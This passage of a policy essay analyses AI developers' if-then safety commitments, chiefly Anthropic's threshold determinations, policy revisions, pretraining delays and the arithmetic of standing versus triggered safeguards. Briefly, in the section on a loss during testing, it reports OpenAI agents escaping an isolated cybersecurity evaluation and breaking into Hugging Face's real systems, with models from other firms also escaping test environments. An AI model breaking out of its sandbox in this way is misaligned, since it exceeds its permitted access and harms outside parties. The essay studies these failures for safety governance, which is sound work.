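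The question is whether the forecast came early enough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with a private version of the same report. The threshold is a twofold speedup in the company's research, and Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up that research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

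METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the factor was 1.97. At that pace, two years of normal progress take about twelve months and six days, compared with twelve months at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish the two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

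If it had, the alarm came 118 days late, and if it hadn't, the alarm may have been early. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it hadn't. METR also thinks the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so even a late alarm probably came before the danger.

An outside assessment of Anthropic's research in October leaves the question open. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, two years of normal progress could take anywhere from 8 to 18 months.

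With so much uncertainty, a developer that waits until its central estimate reaches 2 will often be late. It could instead sound the alarm when the upper end of the range reaches 2. If the range stayed as wide in proportion to the central estimate, this would happen when that estimate was about 1.33. If the pace rose steadily from 1 to 2 over a year, the alarm would sound after four months instead of twelve.

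Some of the measurement problems were known well before November. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey had too small a sample, and its questions were not detailed enough. The argument also did not account for the possibility that research would speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. Six months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of that kind of progress.

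Other figures were available earlier but were hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Capabilities were improving nowhere near eight times as fast, so code output could be an early sign of change but could not show when the company had reached the threshold.

Outsiders still can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the determination relied on. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But the redactions make the determination less useful to outsiders,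 just as an insurer's alarm would be less useful to its regulator if only the insurer could see what had set it off.

The trigger also fired before Anthropic had decided how to respond. According to the filing, the company was still evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for much closer recording of important research activity and for AI systems that look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Nobody can yet calculate how long these measures will take to build.

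### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays that some news reports treated as one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down. The measures apply to different stages of a model's life:

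- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It limited the use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six-week pause applies to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the public release, but the essay passages quoted in that article give no length for the release pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports a pause in general release.

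Anthropic held the models back because a test showed that its misuse classifiers were below the standard it wanted for more capable models. This is how an if-then commitment should work when safeguards are not ready, and the pause kept the public from being exposed while the work continued.

Anthropic delayed pretraining for a more general reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation. No actual or suspected incident had led to the decision.

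The published passages do not mention the threshold as a reason for the delay. Both the delay and the determination of 10 November concern future models. Anthropic may have connected the two decisions internally or made them separately, so we can't count the delay as proof that the threshold triggered an escalation.

Six weeks is also a planned duration, not a measured build time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The planned work includes cleaning training data, setting up restricted computing clusters and replacing outside software with in-house software, parts of which could easily take longer than six weeks.

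The effective delay is probably shorter than the official one. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, notes that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company's public claim were false, someone inside would probably expose it. Without the original training schedule, outsiders can't tell how much the delay changed.

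Anthropic will also test waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve its successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a small first step. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, so the trial is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious problem, but would not be enough to build a new safeguard like those of ASL-3.

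### Jumps between releases

In 2025, the warnings came about one release ahead. Whether that is still enough depends on how far apart releases are and how much models improve between them.

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) 69 days later, on 9 November. If new safeguards take six weeks to build, a warning at the first release leaves about four weeks to notice it and decide what to do before the second. If they take 87 days, the time between Anthropic's warning and ASL-3, the exposure window is at least 18 days even if the developer starts at once.

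The margin is much smaller for dangers that arise inside the company. METR's (2026) summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation reports observations as of 23 September, so a version of the model was running at least 47 days before the public release. A warning on 1 September would have given Anthropic at most 22 days before that version existed. For automated research, the relevant date is when staff first use a model, which a schedule built around public releases can miss.

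The jump between those two versions was also large. METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In September, Anthropic reported a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took dozens of AI agents 11 days. Anthropic reports that the new model did it in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. That speedup probably overstates the improvement, because the number of agents may have differed and the second attempt came after a complete proof existed. It still suggests that a warning level set a few percent below the dangerous level would be of little use.

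Developers increasingly can't measure that distance. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, but METR still concluded from other evidence that it was roughly on trend and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

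The UK institute's cyber tests show how a single test can fail as an early warning. On the hardest range, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An alert set at a 50% success rate would have given no warning between those two models. An easier test would have helped, because Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, several months before the results on the hardest range. A developer would therefore do better with a series of increasingly difficult tests than with a score threshold on one test.

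Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

A measure available during training would give more time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Each developer would set limits on this and other measures, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

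Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own figures. But loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at tasks such as coding. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A developer could use loss to trigger an early review, but would still need to test the finished model.

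### A loss during testing

The clearest failure on record came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Evaluations are supposed to provide warning before a model can do harm. Here the harm occurred during the evaluation, so the lead time was zero at best. Neither delaying the release nor reacting faster to the test results would have prevented it. The developer needed adequate protection in place before it started the test.

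OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and that isolation was a standing safeguard. The incident shows that the standing margin was too small, but we don't know whether a somewhat larger one would have prevented it. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal testing environments that summer, in some cases reaching real systems. These failures look correlated, so it is risky to assume that each company's test environment fails independently.

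OpenAI and Anthropic responded after the losses had occurred. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Both responses resemble an insurer's alarm that sounds when the surplus falls, and they came in time only because the damage was limited.

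No known catastrophe linked to the models concerned has followed any of the six escalations in the table. Even if the escalations were independent, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% per escalation, at 95% confidence. They are not independent, because they come from only two companies. The latest ones have also had little time to fail.

We also don't know what would have happened under the other strategy. If Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to every model from September 2023, it would have paid for them for another 20 months, and we have no evidence that they would have prevented a serious incident. The July break-in is the only case where having more protection already in place might have changed the outcome.

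Fable and Mythos come closest to a direct comparison, because Anthropic runs the same model under stronger and weaker safeguards at the same time. But only approved organisations and individuals can use the version with weaker safeguards, so a low rate of misuse among them would mainly reflect how well Anthropic chose its customers.

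## Weighing what waiting saves against broken commitments

A trigger's main attraction is that the developer doesn't pay for stronger safeguards until it needs them. For an insurer, part of the gain from paying later came from interest. An AI developer needs some other return on waiting, and that return has to outweigh the risk that it never puts the promised safeguards in place.

### What takes the place of interest

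Suppose that stronger safeguards cost one unit a year, counting computing power, staff and the harmless requests they block. Over five years, a standing margin costs 5 units. There is a 60% chance that the dangerous ability appears, and if it does, it appears after two years. By then, research has made the safeguards 30% cheaper. A perfect trigger puts them in place only for the remaining three years, and only if the ability appears, so it costs 0.6 × 3 × 0.7 = 1.26 units on average, which is 3.74 less than the standing margin.

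| Source of the saving | Units saved |
|---|---|
| No stronger safeguards in the first two years | 2.00 |
| No spending later if the danger never appears | 1.20 |
| Cheaper safeguards if it does | 0.54 |

Much of the first saving goes to users, who get a useful model sooner and with fewer mistaken refusals.

Anthropic's first policy promised stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. A developer that had already built safeguards for that danger alone would have wasted the effort.

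The saving from cheaper safeguards is less certain, since safeguards don't improve just because a developer waits. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritised the company's classifiers largely because the policy pressed them to make models resist jailbreaks. Anthropic has also kept improving its ASL-3 safeguards while using them. If safeguards improve through use, a developer with a standing margin benefits from that improvement too, just as an insurer can earn interest on its reserves.

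When a measure is slow to build, waiting for a warning can mean years of paused development or inadequate security. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, abilities that would call for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar. If the security takes four years to build and the warning comes two years before it is needed, a developer that starts at the warning must spend two years either paused or running an exposed model.

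Starting early can also mean building the wrong protections. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its network, took effort away from ordinary security improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

### Karnofsky's case and its critics

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky originally argued for if-then commitments mainly as a compromise between people who disagree about how near the danger is, and less as a way to reduce cost. If escalation costs 100 units, someone who thinks the dangerous ability has a 90% chance of appearing expects to pay 90, and someone who thinks it has a 2% chance expects to pay 2. A standing margin would cost both of them 100. The second person would probably oppose it, so the realistic alternative to a trigger may be no extra protection.

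Karnofsky also saw practical benefits. With a commitment in place, evaluators know what to test for, and a company can plan its safeguards backwards from the date when it expects to need them. Regulators can later adopt the rules that work. But he did not think the approach suited harms that build up through many small incidents, and he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

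The compromise covers what to do if the ability arrives, but experience has shown that people can also disagree about whether it has. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single clear line.

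Critics' more basic objection is that these policies don't state how much risk is acceptable. A risk tolerance would set a maximum probability for a given harm over a given period. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The Carnegie primer suggests a figure of 10%, but uses it to define a dangerous ability rather than an acceptable risk. Safeguards would apply once a novice had a 10% chance of success with the model's help.

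In the five-year example, incidents occur once every ten years on average. If the tolerance is 0.01 expected overwhelming incidents over the five years, the developer needs a standing margin of 50 with the heavy tail but only 3.9 with the light one. A margin of 10 is then far too small for the heavy tail and more than enough for the light one. Without a tolerance, nobody can say whether a margin of 10 is adequate, even if they know the tail exactly.

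Without a number, more is also left to the developer's judgement. GovAI warns that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, and so will be "grading its own homework". An outside reviewer can check some of this if the company shares enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the February risk report.

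Karnofsky replies that rigid rules can do harm, because developers know too little to choose the right safeguards years ahead, and staff who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He wants the most risk reduction for a given cost to the business, and expects outsiders to pressure companies by comparing their published risk reports.

This is a good argument against promising a detailed list of controls for a model several generations away. It is a weaker argument against promising a risk tolerance, because a company can say how much risk it would accept without yet knowing how to stay within that limit. With so little data on severe losses, outsiders could not check the company's risk estimate very well, but they could at least see if the company raised the limit.

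### When the promise may not be kept

Let q be the chance that the developer carries out the escalation once the alarm has sounded. (In the formula for missed alarms, q was the chance of a miss.) If the developer does not escalate, protection stays at the weaker level m for the rest of the period. The expected share of time under the weaker safeguards is then

s = (1 − q) + qL/T

With q = 0.9, a three-month window and a five-year period, s is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. A 10% chance of a broken promise therefore does as much harm as a 10% chance of a missed alarm. Either lowers the equally safe standing margin from 9.5 to 8.7 with the heavy tail, and from 7.9 to 6.9 with the light one. If both failures have a 10% chance and are independent, the developer escalates 81% of the time, and s rises to 23%.

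Developers may be most likely to break a promise when the danger is greatest. Fierce competition, for example, could make a pause expensive and also lead several companies to release dangerous models at once. If incidents are three times as frequent when the developer fails to escalate, then under the heavy tail the trigger is 29% worse than the standing margin, rather than 14.5% worse.

We can now compare this harm with what waiting saves. Assume again that an overwhelming incident costs 1,000 times as much as five years of escalation, that the danger is either present from the start or never appears, and that there are no missed or false alarms. Waiting for the trigger costs less overall than a standing margin only if the chance of real danger is below these levels:

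| Chance that the developer keeps its promise | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 75% |
| 50% | 4% | 45% |
| 0% | 2% | 30% |

With the heavy tail, a one-in-ten chance of a broken promise (q = 0.9) lowers the break-even probability of danger from 29% to 12%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of danger should therefore wait if the developer is certain to act, but should prefer the standing margin if q is 0.9.

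### How Anthropic's promises have changed

Anthropic provides the most evidence on q because it keeps a public record of its revisions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight since September 2023. Six of them changed at least one capability threshold, and seven bear on the alarms or on what follows them:

| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
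| October 2024 | Self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; new threshold for AI research | One alarm weaker, one added |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two | More alarms |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Smaller escalation |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause; stronger security becomes an industry recommendation | Less certain escalation |
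| April 2026 | Research threshold means faster AI progress, not more productive researchers | Probably a later alarm |
| May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Research threshold not met if overall progress is constant or slowing | Later alarm |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company explained that the relevant danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees stealing the weights would have little effect on it. That may be right, but the escalation covered less than Anthropic had promised two months earlier. A developer can therefore escalate as promised but deliver a smaller M than it promised.

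The February 2026 rewrite was the largest retreat. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required a published case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Two weeks later the rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement. (Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, so it did part of this work anyway.)

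Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and it might not be able to meet the highest security standards alone. Karnofsky adds that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the policy would otherwise have forced a pause with little public benefit. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

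So a developer facing a demanding escalation may refuse to carry it out, or may avoid declaring that it has met the threshold. Requiring a less demanding response could therefore make these declarations more reliable. Anthropic's determination in November that it had met its research threshold offers some support for this, since meeting that threshold no longer commits it to a pause. But this is only one case, and a more reliable declaration is of limited use if it leads to little action.

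Many people had understood the old policy as a firm commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The old policy did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thinks it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently later.

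GovAI reaches a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which the company believed would leave it behind less careful developers. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is the option GovAI prefers. GovAI's argument defends Anthropic's honesty but also implies that q was already low for the most expensive escalations.

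Anthropic rewrote two thresholds before its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such actors, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

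That looks like a higher bar, but the definition also now covers more weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied the threshold only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current version includes weapons that could do comparable damage. We can't tell whether the models would have met the old threshold, because they might help with the less destructive weapons but not with the worst ones.

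The other rewritten threshold covers automated research. Its July revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR believes had plausibly crossed it.

Anthropic did carry out the ASL-3 escalation, at what it calls reasonable cost. Karnofsky describes teams across the company fitting the new classifiers into its products, handling complaints about blocked requests, deciding who should get exemptions and making sure that partners who sold the models used the same protections. He doubts that this would have happened without something like the policy. The November pause also went ahead, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. That one rise proves little beyond the fact that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

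A single value of q therefore misses the most important pattern, which is that Anthropic carried out an escalation it could manage but withdrew much more demanding promises before it had to keep them. A value of 0.9 may be reasonable for better misuse filters, but it is probably far too high for security against states or for a long pause while competitors continue.

### Making escalation a legal duty

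A law could raise q, because a developer could not simply withdraw and competitors would have to follow the same rule. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation and independent auditors, and thought workable rules might be ready in about two years. By February 2026, California, New York and the EU had begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause.

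GovAI argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for such laws. Anthropic has since made more specific proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a plan from June that includes mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November, Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and control over the pace of frontier development.

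Axios expected opponents to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. The concern is reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a small one. Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary work, though a law would have to define which developers qualify.

Karnofsky favours a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers argue that their models are safe. If an outside body judges whether the argument is good enough, uncertainty no longer benefits the developer. This would address the ambiguity that weakened Anthropic's thresholds, but it would also delay some harmless models.

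Making a commitment legally binding does not make the alarm more accurate. US bank regulators were legally required to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels, and they largely did, but the capital measure gave too little warning. In the five-year example, suppose a law raises q from 0.9 to 0.99 while the chance of a missed alarm stays at 10%. The share of time under weaker safeguards falls from 23% to 15%, and missed alarms account for about two-thirds of that 15%.

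### Which retreats outsiders can see

Developers can abandon a standing margin too. If a developer has a 10% chance of doing so at a random moment during the five years, the weaker safeguards are in force for 5% of the time on average. This is the same share as for a three-month delay that is sure to happen. It is much lower than the 14.5% for a trigger with q = 0.9, because a standing margin has usually provided some protection before the developer drops it.

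The comparison also depends on how soon anyone notices a lapse in safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers that the company had not noticed. The Next Web reports that 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off, apparently because of the same lapse. If such a gap affected every user, the weaker safeguards would be in force for 18% of a five-year period, which is worse than the trigger with q = 0.9. This gap affected only part of Anthropic's traffic, so the loss of protection was smaller.

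| Retreat | What outsiders can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a threshold | The old and new wording | By the day the change takes effect |
| Deciding that a model falls short of a threshold | The conclusion, but often not the evidence | When the company publishes its assessment |
| Loosening filters on a public model | Any change that testers can detect | At once if someone tests, otherwise in a later report |
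| A lapse in filters on contractor or internal use | Nothing until the company finds and reports it | At least eleven months after it began, in the known case |

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish them by the date they take effect. For safeguards, the company promises to follow the practices described in its risk reports or to report notable changes, generally in a later report. A safeguard change could therefore be missing from these reports for about seven months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on a public model this year.

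Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. A less candid developer could have had a similar lapse without outsiders learning of it.

Outsiders can therefore check a standing safeguard more easily than a capability judgement, but only if they have access to it. Anyone can send test requests to a public model, but outsiders can't send them through a contractor's account or inspect the company's internal security. A developer could find many such lapses itself by sending known dangerous requests through every channel each day and alerting staff whenever the filters fail to block one.

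## Choosing a standing minimum and a trigger together

A developer can combine a standing margin with a trigger by keeping some safeguards in force at all times and adding stronger ones when an alarm sounds. The standing safeguards have to cover whatever the alarm misses, so the developer should choose them before choosing the alarm.

### Name the ruinous loss

Every later number depends on which loss counts as ruin, and existing definitions differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the UK government's risk register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths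 or tens of billions of pounds. OpenAI sets it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

With a tail index of 0.7, losses above $1 billion are about 25 times as frequent as losses above $100 billion, so a margin that is adequate for a $100 billion line can be far too small for a $1 billion line. The $1 billion line may suit a legal duty, but a country can usually recover from a loss of that size. For ruin, a better line is the smallest loss that nobody could absorb or reverse. Losses can be measured in different units for different dangers. Anterola and colleagues count deaths for biological attacks and dollars for cyberattacks, which avoids putting a price on a life.

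### Estimate what could come without warning

The developer next needs to estimate the largest loss that could happen before the alarm leads to any extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum lists a lack of adequate warning as a typical feature of the risks that safety frameworks cover. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the estimate has to include models the developer is still testing.

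Because so few severe incidents are on record, scenarios are more useful here than a fitted tail. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. When an attack has several steps, they multiply the chances that each step succeeds. If there are two ways to take a step, the attacker needs only one to work.

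Suppose phishing and a software flaw each give an attacker a 20% chance of getting into a network. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36%. If the attack then needs three more steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 4.5% of the time. If an AI model raises each of those three chances to 80%, the attack succeeds 18% of the time, about four times as often.

The inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. Expected harm is also an average, while the standing minimum has to withstand an unusually bad case. To plan for that case, the developer should ask how many systems the model could affect before someone shut it off. If nothing limits that number, the developer should impose a limit before going further.

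### Set the standing minimum

The minimum matters most when the alarm fails, so the developer should choose its size for that case. In the earlier five-year example with the 1/x tail, a margin of m that never rises gives 0.5/m expected overwhelming incidents. If the developer would accept at most 0.065 expected incidents when the alarm fails, m must be at least 7.7, which we round up to 8. If the developer sets a stricter target of about 0.05 when the alarm works, the escalated level is 10.

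How a developer releases a model also affects the minimum. Anterola and colleagues adjust expected harm for this, treating public access through the developer's own service as the baseline. Restricted access reduces the harm, and publishing the weights can increase it, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections. Publishing the weights also makes a later top-up impossible, so the developer then needs the full margin of 10 on the day of release.

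*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other events are. A standing minimum is closer to a guarantee than to an estimate. Touzet and colleagues warn that firm guarantees are hard to give for AI because its inner workings are so opaque. The minimum should therefore rely as much as possible on measures that work however the model behaves, such as network isolation.

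### Place the alarm

The developer and its experts have to agree in advance on the level of ability that counts as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) also recommends settling thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disputes over finished results do more damage.

Suppose that a capability index rises 12 points a year, escalation takes three months and a release can jump 5 points between tests. In the worst case, one model scores just below the alarm level and the next scores 5 points higher. During the three months of escalation, capability rises another 3 points. The alarm must therefore sit at least 8 points below the danger:

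distance = largest jump between tests + growth rate × escalation time

The escalation time must include any delay in noticing the result. The formula also assumes steady progress during the escalation. If another 5-point release could arrive in those three months, the distance must be 10 points, or the developer must hold that release back.

This distance is a standing margin, measured in capability. At normal growth, a model exactly at the alarm level is eight months from the danger. The stronger safeguards are ready after three months, so the developer pays for them for five months before it needs them, even if the feared jump in capability never happens. Like Google's safety buffer, the margin gives no protection if the test fails to detect the danger.

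Published scores suggest that 8 points may be too few. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic calculates a similar index from different benchmarks, so its points are not directly comparable. The table applies the formula to both indexes, for an escalation that takes three months.

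| Index and jump | Growth per year | Jump | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 14 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, at the 2024 pace | 16.4 | 9 | 13 |
| The same jump, at the pace from November 2025 to April 2026 | 43.6 | 9 | 20 |

The Anthropic figures come from Anterola and colleagues, who read the scores off a chart. That 9-point jump took 61 days, but scores can jump much further when a developer releases less often. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark scores 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, which came out a year earlier. Such a developer needs to run tests during development. The framework template from METR (2025) includes trigger points for both full evaluations and lighter ones. If lighter tests halve the largest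 jump in the worked example, the distance falls from 8 points to 5.5.

Measurement error increases the distance. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points on either side of its score, and allowing for that would raise the distance in the worked example to 11. In a template, METR calls for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", but the developer still has to choose the size of the margin.

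Capability growth can also speed up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found on three measures that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. If growth doubled to 24 points a year, the alarm in the worked example would have to be set 11 points below the danger level. If growth tripled, it would have to be set 14 points below.

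A general index can still miss a jump in one dangerous skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each dangerous skill therefore needs its own tests in addition to the index. These tests need to be hard enough that models don't reach a perfect score, because a perfect score doesn't show how much further the ability goes.

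### Fix the escalation and its deadline

The developer now has to commit to the three months used in the calculation. It has to say which safeguards it will add, who decides that the alarm has sounded, and when the safeguards must be working. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks use one threshold for dangerous ability and another for whether the model is safe enough with safeguards. The deadline should apply to meeting the safety threshold, because a developer can install a classifier on time and find that it doesn't work.

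Google says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific measures, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about capabilities far beyond the frontier. Waiting is reasonable for distant thresholds, but for the next threshold, spending two months choosing safeguards would add 2 points to the alarm distance. A developer that can't yet name its safeguards can at least commit to a fallback that needs no design work, such as taking the model out of use until the safeguards are ready.

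The Forum counts avoiding "premature investment in safeguards" as an advantage of if-then commitments. A developer can keep much of that advantage by building and testing a safeguard early but leaving it switched off, because much of the cost comes from running it. If activation then takes two weeks instead of three months, the alarm distance falls to about 5.5 points.

### Test the whole plan

If everything goes as expected, an alarm set 8 points below the dangerous level leaves no exposure window. But a release that jumps 8 points instead of 5 can move from just below the alarm to the dangerous level. If the developer keeps the model in use, people are then exposed for the full three months that escalation takes, as in the earlier example with margins of 5 and 10.

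The next table adds a standing minimum of 8 to that example. It measures the developer's burden in margin-years, the size of the margin times the number of years the developer holds it, over the two years before the danger exists.

| Plan | Cost before the danger, in margin-years | Expected overwhelming incidents, heavy tail (1/x) | Expected overwhelming incidents, light tail (exp(−x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
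| Trigger from 5 to 10 | 10 | 0.0525 | 0.00019 |
| Trigger from 8 to 10 | 16 | 0.0506 | 0.000030 |
| Standing margin of 10 | 20 | 0.0500 | 0.000023 |

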